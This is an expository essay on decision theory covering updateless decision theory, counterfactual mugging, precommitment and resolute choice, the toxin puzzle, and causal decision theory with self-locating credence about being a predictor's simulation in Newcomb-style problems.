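- Refuse: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

Given what you now know, though, paying makes you $100 poorer and changes nothing else. The UDT agent still pays. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that CDT and EDT agents refuse when asked, although both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand.

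She doesn't need a perfect predictor to reach this verdict. With 99% accuracy, paying is worth $4,900 and refusing $50, and paying is better at any accuracy above 50.5%. The coin doesn't have to be fair either, since with a perfect predictor, paying is the better policy whenever the prior chance of heads is above 1/101.

Nesov rules out some easy reasons for paying. You can't have signed a contract, because you learned of the deal only after the toss. You also can't justify paying by saying that another version of you is collecting the $10,000, because he stipulates that even if quantum mechanics implies many parallel worlds, the coin landed tails in almost all of them.

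Counterfactual mugging is a harder case for the updateless agent than the transparent boxes. With the boxes, an agent who takes only one usually leaves with $1,000,000, and if she were disposed to take both, she would probably never have seen a full box. In counterfactual mugging, the request comes on tails whatever her policy is, so she can't say that refusing would have made her situation unlikely.

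A symmetric version removes the unlucky outcome. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. People who would pay either way are certain to gain $9,900, and people who would refuse either way get nothing. This answers the complaint that the payer loses money in the only world that exists. Someone who judges acts after the toss can still object that, whichever way the coin landed, a payer who kept her $100 just this once would leave with $10,000.

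### Dai's rule

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks what code a decision-making program should have. The program S receives a string X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and returns a string Y. Dai treats the physical world as a larger program that calls S at various points. If S returns Y on input X, every part of the world that calls S with X receives Y. The choice also affects any part of the world that runs a different program logically guaranteed to give the same output. Yudkowsky and Soares later called this relation subjunctive dependence.

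The agent doesn't know which program the world is, so her code includes a list of candidates. For each possible output Y, she forms a probability distribution P_Y over the ways those candidates might run, E1, E2 and so on, and picks the output with the highest expected utility:

> UDT, 2009 version: on input X, return the Y that maximises Σ P_Y(E1, E2, …) · U(E1, E2, …)

A "mathematical intuition subroutine", which Dai doesn't specify, computes P_Y. The agent never revises her probabilities in response to the input X. She uses it only to identify which calls to S she is deciding.

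Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. (He swaps the sides of the coin, but I keep Nesov's.) On tails, the program subtracts $100 if S pays when told "tails". On heads, it adds $10,000 if the predictor forecasts that S would pay when told "tails". Paying gives 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050 on average, and refusing gives $100 either way, so paying is again better by $4,950.

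It may sound as though an agent who never updates can't learn from experience. Dai answers this with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. The agent sees the balls drawn one at a time, and before each draw she states a probability that the next ball is red. She wants the highest expected logarithmic score, which rewards her for giving a high probability to what then happens. Suppose the first ball was red, and let r be the probability she states next. Half of all possible orders start with a red ball, and the second ball is red in 4/9 of those. The part of her expected score that depends on r is therefore

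> ½ × [4/9 × log r + 5/9 × log(1 − r)]

This is highest at r = 4/9, the same value an ordinary Bayesian would give. The Bayesian discards the orders that start with white and doubles the weight of the others, which doubles the whole expression and doesn't change which r is best.

The two ways of reasoning differ when the agent's response to one observation affects what happens in worlds where she observes something else. In the urn example, what she says after a red ball has no effect on the orders that start with white. In counterfactual mugging, what she does on tails affects what she receives on heads.

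Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give a general reason to prefer choosing a policy. An agent who chooses between policies can always choose to behave like one who updates, because that behaviour is itself a policy, but an agent who updates can't always behave like one who chose the best policy. Choosing a policy therefore can't do worse when judged from before the observation. The argument doesn't settle whether that is the right time to judge from.

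### From one output to the whole map

The 2009 rule selects an output for the input the agent has actually received. Dai had assumed that agents using this rule would follow the best overall policy, but in February 2010 he published a counterexample.

A predictor makes two copies of you and numbers them 1 and 2. You are copy 1. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise, they get nothing.

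Under the 2009 rule, copy 1 must work out what choosing A implies about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options earn nothing. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A, so both options earn $10 and copy 1 might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they earn nothing.

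In the revised theory, which Dai called UDT1.1, each copy sets her number aside and compares complete maps from numbers to choices:

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two maps tie. Both copies run the same code and break the tie the same way, for example by taking whichever map comes first. Each then looks up her own number, so copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. If both had chosen at random, they would have succeeded only half the time.

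McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule as a formula:

> EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

Here f is a map from inputs to outputs, E is a way the world might run, and M(f, E) is the weight that the agent's mathematical intuition assigns to E if she implements f. She finds the map f* with the highest total and returns f*(X) on input X. The ranking of maps doesn't depend on X, so she can find f* once and reuse it.

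Some readers thought the 2009 rule could handle the example after all. The copies are given different numbers, so copy 1's mathematical intuition might imply that A leads to success while copy 2's implies that B does. That would work, but their intuitions would then already contain the solution to the coordination problem before the copies applied the rule.

The revision also has limits. If two agents run different programs and the predictor labels them with a spade and a club instead of numbers, they may list the maps in different orders. Dai called the revision straightforward only when all the agents have the same code and preferences. He thought reasoning about logical connections between agents might not be enough to produce a fair outcome when their preferences differ.

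The idea of choosing between whole policies is older than UDT. Soares and Fallenstein trace it to the philosopher David Gauthier, who defended it in 1994, and cite a decision procedure similar to Dai's that Christopher Meacham published in 2010.

Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT formula selects a single output, as Dai's 2009 rule does, although they say in a footnote that they prefer to select policies. The difference between selecting an output and selecting a policy matters in some multi-agent problems, such as the one with the numbered copies. In the transparent boxes problem, both methods lead to the same act, but the UDT1.1 agent decides what to do with a full box and with an empty one together, so she doesn't need the probability q from the FDT calculation.

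### Why the agent needs no self-locating credence

Soares and Fallenstein apply policy selection to a blackmailer who releases a computer virus only if he predicts that his victim will pay to disable it. The updateless agent refuses to pay even after she sees the virus. They write that she acts "as if" she can't tell whether she is really seeing it or is only the blackmailer's prediction. But she doesn't have to believe that she might be the prediction, or assign that a probability. For each world her prior allows, she counts the effects of her policy everywhere it operates, including in the blackmailer's prediction, and she weights the worlds by their prior probabilities.

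The Sleeping Beauty problem shows how this works when there really are several instances. Suppose that at each waking the researchers offer Beauty a ticket that costs c dollars and pays $1 if the coin landed heads. If her policy is to buy, she buys one ticket on heads and two on tails:

> 0.5 × (1 − c) + 0.5 × (−2c) = 0.5 − 1.5c

She should buy if the ticket costs less than 33 cents, which is also what a thirder would pay. If the researchers cancel any purchase made on Tuesday, buying is worth 0.5 × (1 − c) − 0.5 × c = 0.5 − c, and she should pay up to 50 cents. Neither calculation includes a probability that today is Monday, so she doesn't have to choose between halfing and thirding.

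*Anthropic Decision Theory* describes itself as the version of UDT for problems in which reasoners have to take account of their own existence or position. UDT doesn't show that self-locating credences are mistaken, and a CDT agent who uses thirding can also endorse the best policy. But a UDT agent has to say how gains to different instances add up. Dai's utility function applies to whole histories of the world, so it must already specify whether $10 for one copy is as good as $10 for another. An agent who cares only about "me" has to decide what "me" means before she can use the rule.

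### Whose prior, and from how far back?

A UDT agent judges policies by a prior, and which policy she prefers can depend on whether she uses her prior from an earlier or later time. A commenter on Nesov's post illustrated this by adding a second predictor, No-mega, to Nesov's original one, Omega. No-mega asks you for nothing. It gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have refused Omega, and nothing otherwise.

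Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. The two are equal when p is 99/299, or about 33%. (A commenter calculated 9/29, but that figure treats the $100 payment as $1,000.)

Once Omega is in front of you and the coin has landed tails, whether you should pay depends on which probabilities you use. If you use the ones you had before you knew which predictor you would meet, and you thought the two equally likely, refusing has an expected value of $5,000 and paying $2,475. If you use the ones you had after Omega appeared but before you learned the result of the toss, paying is better by $4,950. If you use your present probabilities, refusing is better by $100. The instruction to be updateless doesn't specify which of these starting points to use.

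One reply in the comments was that once Omega has appeared, the chance that it exists is about 1. That is true, but it relies on the kind of updating that the theory forbids for the coin. Another reply was that there could equally well be a predictor who rewards people for paying Omega, so the imaginary predictors cancel out. This works only if the prior gives them about equal weight, an assumption that doesn't follow from the theory.

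In Dai's 2009 design, the prior is part of the agent's specification. Whoever writes the program gives it a list of possible worlds and a utility function over how they run. Dai suggested that by default the list should contain every mathematical structure. If the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in the others, they can be represented by a probability and a separate utility function for each world. The "prior" then expresses how much the agent cares about each world. The agent uses the prior it was given, but a person has no written specification, and Dai regarded translating human preferences into this form as a major open problem.

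A comment on Dai's post suggested instead that, on input X, the agent should return whatever her creator would have put in a giant table of responses when writing the code. The agent therefore inherits her creator's judgements as of that date. If two designers would each want their program to defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, both programs defect, even if they could have done better by cooperating.

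### Facts of logic

The same difficulty arises for calculations the agent has done. In this version, the predictor uses the twentieth decimal digit of π instead of a coin, and neither of you has worked out the digit when it decides on the deal. If the digit is even, the predictor will ask you for $100. If the digit is odd, it will give you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid had the digit been even. Before either of you works out the digit, you give odd and even probability 1/2 each, so paying is again worth $4,950. The predictor then works out the digit and asks you for the $100, and you check the calculation and find that the digit is 6.

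An agent who follows Dai's 2009 rule would now refuse to pay if her mathematical intuition takes account of the calculation. She hasn't updated on any observation, but under her intuition the digit is now even in every possible world, so paying costs her $100 in all of them. Choosing a whole map doesn't change this. She would pay only if she were also updateless about logic, judging her policies by the probabilities she gave to mathematical claims before she did the calculation.

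But she needs some logic to judge a policy. If she goes back to before she had worked anything out, she can't tell what a policy would lead to, or that the predictor would foresee it. If she goes back only a moment, she already knows the digit. She needs a starting point between the two, and the theory doesn't provide one.

A bargaining game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev shows what an agent can lose by calculating first. A human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The program follows a version of UDT that searches for proofs about the outcome of each option, and it can simulate the human completely. The human has heard that UDT agents are excellent predictors, so he writes 9 and expects the program to adapt. The program predicts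 the 9 and writes 1, the best reply, so it gets $1 and he gets $9.

Suppose the program had instead decided to write 5 before it worked out the human's number. A human who understood this would do best to write 5 too. But if he wrote 9 anyway, both would get nothing. Ignoring the human's number helps the program only if the human's choice depends on the program's policy.

In a 2023 draft on logically updateless decisions, Martín Soto argued that there is a deeper problem than where to start. A predictor can find out what you would do if a coin landed tails by running your decision process with "tails" as the input, and this involves no inconsistency. But suppose the digit of π is odd and the predictor wants to know what you would do if it were even. It can tell the simulated you that the digit is even, but you can calculate the digit, discover that this is false and perhaps conclude that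 you are in a simulation. The predictor would have to alter your calculation as well, and there is no principled way to identify which part of your reasoning counts as computing that digit.

Soto has looked at using logical induction, the method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that Demski mentioned in defence of FDT. One critic doubts that this approach works in general, because it may hold too many details of the impossible world fixed.

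Another suggestion is to treat working out a logical fact as an experience like any other. You might have made a mistake, so you can be updateless about seeming to find that the digit is even, just as you can about seeing tails. The objection is that the alternative world then contains a version of you who has miscalculated. Her choice may differ from the one you would make if you reasoned correctly and the digit really were odd. It also becomes harder to treat her as a version of you the better you are at arithmetic.

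Dai has since said that it is unclear what metaphysics would make sense of being updateless about logic. He thinks being updateless about ordinary events makes more sense because it fits well with modal realism, the view that other possible worlds are as real as our own. On that view, someone who pays on tails can think of herself as benefiting a person in a world where the coin landed heads. There is no possible world where the twentieth decimal digit of π is odd, so someone who pays because that digit is even can't think of her payment this way.

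## Causal decision theory with binding commitments made in advance

A CDT agent can get most of what an updateless agent gets if she learns about the predictor before it studies her. If she signs a contract to take only box B and the predictor studies her afterwards, her signature helps cause the money to be in the box, so she has a causal reason to sign. If she first hears of the problem when the boxes are already in front of her, she takes both. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so, and he thinks that nobody can rationally decide to one-box when the time comes.

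### What a commitment is worth

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver judges 99% of promises correctly. If the woman has bound herself to pay, her promise is true. She loses the $1,000 fare in 99% of cases, and in the other 1% the driver wrongly takes her for a liar and leaves her to die, a loss of $1,000,000. If she is going to refuse and knows it, she can only lie. The driver then leaves her behind 99% of the time, and otherwise she rides for free. Her expected losses are:

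- Bound to pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- Going to refuse: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Yudkowsky and Soares don't print these totals, which follow from the figures in their version of the problem. The difference is $979,010, the same as for the transparent boxes. That is the most she should pay in the desert for a way to bind herself, assuming she pays whether or not she gets the lift. By the same arithmetic, the commitment is worth something whenever the driver judges more than about 50.03% of promises correctly.

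Once she is in the city, she would pay up to $1,000 to get out of the commitment, so the commitment works only if getting out costs more than that, as it does with the $5,000 contract. CDT then recommends paying the driver. Schwarz has in mind a more drastic kind of binding, in which the agent turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan, so she one-boxes without deciding to.

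Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two senses of the ability to bind oneself. It could be an extra option, an act available now that leads to the same outcome as following a certain plan, or it could be the willpower to carry out whatever one plans. Willpower doesn't help a CDT agent. If her plan agrees with CDT, she would have followed it anyway, and if it doesn't, she can't carry it out and still be a CDT agent. She needs an extra option, such as the contract.

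The option to bind oneself in advance can be valuable even when nobody is predicting anything. In a case that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne published in 2004, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, a loss of 10. No single piece changes whether she accepts finitely or infinitely many, so she takes every piece and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

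### The commitment has to come first

A CDT agent values a commitment only for its effects, so the commitment has to come before whatever the predictor relies on. Meacham describes a predictor who made the forecast before the agent was born. No contract she signs can affect that forecast, so she takes both boxes and typically gets $1,000, even if binding herself would have been easy. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a similar example in which the predictor reads the agent's DNA at birth.

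In the DNA case, no single policy is best by causal standards. From any time after the agent's birth, two-boxing is better by $1,000. But someone who imagines being able to set her genes before she is born would choose genes that lead to one-boxing. The best policy therefore depends on when the agent imagines choosing it and on how the predictor makes the forecast. Cooper and colleagues leave the predictor's method open and compute the ex ante optimal policy by conditioning on the policy, which favours one-boxing in both cases. A causal calculation gives the same answer only from a standpoint early enough for the policy to cause everything that depends on it.

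### The agent that a CDT agent would become

An agent can't sign a contract in advance for every predictor she might meet, but she might deal with them all at once if she could rewrite her own decision procedure. Soares and Fallenstein work out that a CDT agent who did this at time t would make herself always do what a causal calculation made at t would have picked as best. In Newcomb's problem, she would then take one box if the predictor studies her after t, because the change can influence the forecast, but she would still take both boxes if the predictor studied her before t.

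Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays each 1. The agent can modify herself at time 1, someone copies her at time 2, each copy can modify herself at time 3, and they play at time 4. At time 1, she makes herself a cooperator, because the copying will pass the change on to both players and each will get 2. If she does not, neither copy modifies herself at time 3, since each regards the other's choice as causally independent of her own, and they defect and get 1 each. The agent's preferences and the game are the same at both times. The only difference is that by time 3 her choice can no longer affect the other player's move.

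The predictor's evidence may be much older than the forecast, and it is the age of the evidence that matters. In retro blackmail, a variant of Soares and Fallenstein's computer-virus case, the blackmailer is a researcher who has the original source code of a wealthy AI system. As before, he releases the virus only if he expects to be paid. The virus will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million. Before he decides, the system can modify itself so that it would refuse to pay. If it is the kind of system that would do this, he can tell from the original code and will leave it alone.

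A CDT system declines the modification, because nothing it does now affects what the original code implies. If it is sure the code implies payment, it expects the blackmail to come anyway, and the modification would turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein estimate it would pay $49 million to avoid being modified. They conclude that CDT agents who can modify themselves would not arrive at a satisfactory way of making decisions. A causalist can accept their description of what the agents would do but deny that the behavior is a mistake, because on a causal view the modification would make the system worse off.

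Another doubt is whether an agent should bind herself when she doesn't know which predictors she will meet. Schwarz reads the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn as saying that we should all commit to one-boxing in case we ever face Newcomb's problem. He replies with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. It has the same two boxes, but a demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she found that you would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, so people who have committed to one-boxing in the original problem leave with $1,000, and two-boxers leave with $1,001,000.

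If both predictors are perfect, the commitment gains $999,000 in Newcomb's problem and loses $1,000,000 in Newcomb's Revenge, so it is worth making only if Newcomb's problem is at least slightly more likely. No-mega, who rewards people for being unwilling to pay Omega, creates the same difficulty for updateless agents. A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that vengeful demons are rare, whereas people judge each other's characters all the time when deciding whom to trust. Schwarz answered that this might make Newcomb-like problems common if people cared only about things like money or years in prison, but that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so the payoffs are often different.

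### From committing to acting as though committed

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to predictably behave as though one had precommitted. They say that what matters in practice is the act itself, and that an agent who predictably does what she would have committed to do tends to get rich. They claim that FDT agents can do without actual commitments, which take foresight and can cost money.

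This argument needs a further premise. Signing the contract in the desert causes the driver to give the woman a lift, but paying in the city only makes her $1,000 poorer. A causalist can therefore apply the same rule both times and approve of signing but disapprove of paying without a contract. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the argument gets its force from a different one, that agents who act as though they had committed themselves end up with more utility. But causalists dispute that a beneficial disposition makes the acts it leads to rational.

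Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a correct theory to endorse its own use, but a CDT agent who expects to meet predictors would stop using CDT if she could. Meacham agrees that recommending itself counts in a theory's favour, though he allows for exceptions. If you know that you will forget how a coin landed, that your values will change or that you will give in to drink, you may want your future self to follow a different rule, and that is no criticism of the one you follow now. None of these exceptions applies to Eve, who remembers everything, wants the same things throughout and never has a lapse of will. Yet by her own causal calculation she would do better under a different rule.

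A second argument is meant to show that a predictor differs from a lesion even by a causalist's standards. In a 2010 paper, Yudkowsky imagines offering a CDT agent two binding commitments. The first binds her to take one box in Newcomb's problem and takes effect before the prediction. The second binds her not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem and takes effect before the cancer spreads. She accepts the first because it raises her chance of finding $1,000,000 from 1% to 99% and is worth $979,000 to her. She declines the second because she would give up smoking, which is worth $1,000 to her, without improving her chance of survival. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the two problems differ in a way that matters for decisions, although Gibbard and Harper had held that nobody can consistently take one box and smoke.

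The offers show a difference, but a causalist can explain it by their timing. If the first offer came after the prediction, she would decline it too, because accepting would cost her $1,000 and change nothing else. If the predictor had read her DNA at birth, she would decline it at any age. A causalist therefore treats the predictor differently from the lesion only while she can still influence the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares need the difference to last until she is standing in front of the boxes, so they rely on subjunctive dependence, which a causalist doesn't accept as a reason for acting.

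Some causal theorists accept that it can be rational to bind yourself to an act that will be irrational when the time comes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this sort of view to Simon Burgess, citing a 2004 paper, and to James Joyce, citing a 2015 conversation. They say both accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne hold a similar view about Eve. They deny that her inability to bind herself is a deficiency and say only that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". Schwarz goes further and has some sympathy for the idea that an ideally rational agent would be able to bind herself.

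Meacham generalises the defence of Eve into the principle that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He rejects this principle because adding a binding option creates a different problem, and doing well there doesn't make the result in the original problem any less troubling. He compares the principle to excusing a theory's bad advice on the grounds that an omniscient agent would have been fine. He accepts that a theory is not at fault for a result that no theory could avoid without binding, but points out that some theories do avoid Eve's disaster. The principle wouldn't fully protect CDT in any case, because an agent who can bind herself still loses out when the forecast came before her birth.

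### Resolute choice and the toxin puzzle

Some of the theories that Meacham mentions come from an older debate about whether to carry out a plan that no longer looks best. Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) contrasts sophisticated and resolute choosers. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want to do later and picks the best of the plans she would actually carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and sticks to it, even if by then she would otherwise prefer something else. In the desert, a resolute agent pays even if she has signed no contract. A sophisticated CDT agent foresees that she would not pay, so she signs a contract if she can and otherwise expects the driver to leave.

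Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. Some are defenses of not reconsidering what one has already decided. Others are based on evaluating ways of deliberating instead of individual acts. On these arguments, it is rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads to an act that goes against one's present preferences. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, holds that an agent is in rational control when she acts on her earlier decision, and denies that the decision works like a mechanism that later takes control and forces her to act. If he is right, an agent could keep to a plan without becoming anything like Schwarz's automaton.

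In 1983, Gregory Kavka published a puzzle about whether a rational agent can form the necessary intention. A billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You keep the money whether or not you drink. Suppose the money is worth 100 to you and the illness costs you 10. Intending to drink and then drinking gives you 90, and doing neither gives you 0. You would get 100 if you could form the intention and then change your mind.

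Kavka thought a rational person couldn't win the money in the toxin puzzle. She knows that by tomorrow afternoon she will have nothing to gain by drinking, so she knows she won't drink, and she can't intend to do something she knows she won't do. The hitchhiker is in the same position, because a driver who detects lies responds to what the hitchhiker believes she will do in the city. A large enough penalty for not drinking would solve the toxin puzzle, as the contract solves the hitchhiker's problem in the desert.

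David Gauthier thought that a rational person could win the money without any penalty. On his view, the rational act tomorrow is the one that is best for your life among those compatible with the intention you sincerely formed tonight, so you drink and end up with 90. The obvious objection is that once the money is in your account, you can get 100 by not drinking. Gauthier replied that a person who has really committed herself can't treat not drinking as an option. His rule relies on an intention formed in advance, so it can't help an agent who first hears of the transparent boxes when she sees them.

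Meacham's cohesive decision theory doesn't require an intention formed in advance. An agent who follows it does what she would have bound herself to do at the start, if she had been able to. She ranks comprehensive strategies, each of which specifies an act for every decision problem she might face:

> CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) · iu(w)

Here s is a strategy, w is a way the world might be, and ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities. She finds the strategy with the highest total and does what it prescribes for her present problem. The expression ic(w : s) can stand for her initial credence in w given s, which makes the theory evidential, or for how likely w would be if she followed s, which makes it causal. In a second version, she uses her present utilities and averages over what she now thinks her initial credences might have been, so she doesn't need to remember them.

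An agent who follows cohesive decision theory needs neither willpower nor foresight. In Eve's case, the theory permits her to stop after some finite number of pieces, whereas the rules of McClennen and Gauthier require her to stop if she has planned to. If a predictor studied her last week, an agent who follows the causal version takes only box B, even if both boxes are transparent and full, because she would have bound herself to do so at the start of her life. If the predictor made the forecast before her birth, she takes both boxes, because binding herself would have made no difference. An agent who follows the evidential version can take only box B in that case too, provided her initial credences link her strategy to the forecast.

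## Causal decision theory with a credence of being the simulation

A CDT agent who hasn't precommitted can still have a causal reason to take one box. She may be the simulation that the predictor runs to forecast her choice. If so, the predictor hasn't filled box B yet, and taking one box will cause the predictor to put $1,000,000 there. Whether she should take one box depends on how likely she thinks she is to be the simulation.

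### The argument and its history

The statistician Radford Neal asks in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) how the predictor manages to be so accurate, a question he thinks philosophers had overlooked. People often predict each other's behaviour, but almost any memory might affect the choice of someone who finds Newcomb's problem hard. Neal infers that the predictor must measure the relevant parts of the brain and simulate it on a very powerful computer. If functionalism is right, and the same mental processes produce a mind whatever they run on, the simulation is a second conscious being, and you can't know that you aren't it. You should then take only box B, because this may get the real you $1,000,000 and at worst costs the real you $1,000.

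Neal had written a paper on this idea about twenty years earlier, but the journal *Mind* rejected it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached the same conclusion independently in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*. He imagines someone who chooses by counting the letters in the names of his childhood summer camp and a counsellor he disliked there. Anyone who can foresee that choice must have access to those memories, so Aaronson calls the prediction "you-complete", meaning that whoever can make it can predict anything else about you. In the comments he requires somewhat less, saying that the predictor has to reproduce your choice and whatever it might depend on, so a copy of you exists at least while you are choosing.

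The blogger Count Iblis published the idea a month after Aaronson, and others have since rediscovered it. In a version from Constructor Theory, a website about an approach to physics, the chooser is an automaton and the prize is puppies. A mathematics student who couldn't find the argument anywhere set it out in a forum post, *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, and Neal replied with a link to his paper.

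One reader of the student's post objected that a theory on which choices affect earlier events is not CDT. The student answered by putting the events in order:

1. The predictor picks a person and simulates her in front of imitation boxes, telling the simulation that it has already made its forecast.
2. The simulation chooses, and the predictor bases its real forecast on that choice.
3. The predictor presents the real boxes to the real person, who chooses.

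Every cause comes before its effect. Only the simulation's choice influences the forecast, but neither the simulation nor the real person knows which one she is. Neal added in the comments that people often act without knowing whether someone else has already decided. If you don't know whether your colleague has chosen a restaurant, telling her what you would like makes sense because it will affect her decision if she hasn't made it yet. You don't have to believe that it could change a decision she has already made.

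Neal also thinks the argument answers the objection that a friend who can see into box B would advise taking both boxes. He says that if you are the simulation, the friend may not exist, and that if the friend does exist and understands the situation, he will advise taking one. Neal is right about the advice only if the friend could be simulated too. A friend who knew that he and the boxes were real would know that your choice couldn't affect the contents, so he would still recommend taking both. But his advice is meant for the real agent, and you don't know whether you are the real agent.

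### How confident does she have to be?

Let c be the agent's credence that she is the simulation, and suppose that the predictor always follows what the simulation does. If she is the simulation, taking one box instead of two makes the real agent $1,000,000 richer, whatever the real agent then does. If she is the real agent, it makes her $1,000 poorer. One-boxing is therefore better by

> c × $1,000,000 − (1 − c) × $1,000

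One-boxing is better when c is above 1/1001 (just under 0.1%). If the predictor runs exactly one simulation, c is 1/2 for both halfers and thirders, and one-boxing is better by $499,500, the figure Cooper and colleagues give.

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* assumes that the agent treats both choices by the other instance as equally likely. One-boxing is then worth $750,250 and two-boxing $250,750, again a difference of $499,500. The difference doesn't depend on this assumption, which adds the same amount to both options, though it may seem odd for the agent to be so unsure about an instance that reasons exactly as she does.

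The threshold for one-boxing is so low that disputes about self-locating credence rarely affect the choice. If the predictor simulates the agent on Tails and uses an old questionnaire on Heads, one-boxing is better by about $332,667 for a thirder, whose credence of being the simulation is 1/3, and by $249,250 for a halfer, whose credence is 1/4. They choose differently only when the chance that the predictor runs a simulation is between 0.1% and about 0.2%, where the thirder takes one box and the halfer takes both. The ex ante optimal policy also switches to one-boxing at 0.1%.

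The argument also does not need a perfect predictor. Neal suggests that the errors could come from a careless assistant who sometimes mishandles the result of an accurate simulation. If the assistant reverses 1% of the forecasts, an agent with a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation still expects $489,500 more from one-boxing than from two-boxing.

### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the predictor runs a simulation that the agent could be. If the predictor works from notes on scratch paper or from her DNA instead, no simulation exists, c is zero, and a CDT agent takes both boxes. If she is unsure which method the predictor uses, a small chance of a simulation is enough for her to take only one box.

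The simulation must also have the same evidence as the real agent, so even a predictor that is honest with real people has to deceive the simulation, for example by telling it that the boxes are already filled.

Finally, the simulation has to care about what the real agent wins. Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* returns to the argument, and a commenter asked what the simulated you finds on opening the box. Another suggested that the predictor might end the simulation once it has the answer. The simulation then has nothing to gain for itself, so an agent who cares only about the instance she is has no reason to take one box. Neal supposes that the simulation has sympathy for the real person, or that the person meant to give the money to charity anyway. Aaronson stipulates that the goal is to maximise the real person's earnings, and the student concedes that this assumption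 may be where the theory fails. Partial concern is enough, though. At a credence of 1/2 that she is the simulation, the agent takes one box if, as the simulation, she would value each dollar the real agent gets at more than a tenth of a cent.

### Seeing a full box

This approach can still apply when the boxes are transparent, even though the agent sees $1,000,000 in box B and seems to have nothing left to cause. The predictor needs to know what she would do on seeing both boxes full. If it finds out by simulating her, it has to show the simulation two full boxes before it has filled the real box B. An agent who sees the money therefore can't rule out that she is the simulation and that the real box is still empty.

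How confident she should be that she is the simulation depends on her policy. Suppose that the predictor is perfect and her policy is to take both boxes whenever she sees them full. The simulation sees two full boxes and takes both, so the predictor leaves the real box B empty, and the real agent never sees it full. If she sees box B full, she should therefore be certain that she is the simulation. By taking one box this once, she would cause the predictor to fill the real box B. The real agent, still following the policy, would then take both boxes and get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000.

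Now suppose that her policy is to take only box B when she sees it full. The simulation and the real agent both see a full box, so she has a credence of 1/2 in being either. If she is the simulation and takes both boxes, the real agent finds box B empty and leaves with the $1,000 in box A instead of $1,000,000. If she is the real agent, taking both gains her $1,000. Keeping to one box is better by

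> 0.5 × $999,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,000

Cooper and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if a CDT agent who expects to follow it everywhere else expects no gain from departing from it here. Taking one box after seeing that it is full is ratifiable, but taking both is not. Unlike an FDT or UDT agent, the CDT agent reaches this result while updating on what she sees, although it is weaker evidence than it seemed.

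All this depends on what the predictor shows the simulation. One forum analysis compared predictors who run one simulation, two, or "one and a half". With two, the predictor tests the agent's response to a full box and to an empty one. With one and a half, it shows her one of these and stops if her choice fits (one-boxing fits a full box, and two-boxing an empty one). Otherwise it shows her the other. The table gives what the real agent then finds in box B:

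| Her policy | One simulation, sees B full | One simulation, sees B empty | One and a half | Two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always take one box | full | full | full | full |
| Always take both | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Take one only if B is full | full | empty | same as the first box tested | unspecified |
| Take one only if B is empty | empty | full | unspecified | unspecified |

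The analysis concluded that uncertainty about being simulated leads a CDT agent to take one box, but the second column is an exception. There the simulation always sees that box B is empty, so an agent who sees it full knows she is real and takes both boxes. Taking both is correct, because the best policy against this predictor is to take one box only if B is empty. The real agent then finds B full, takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

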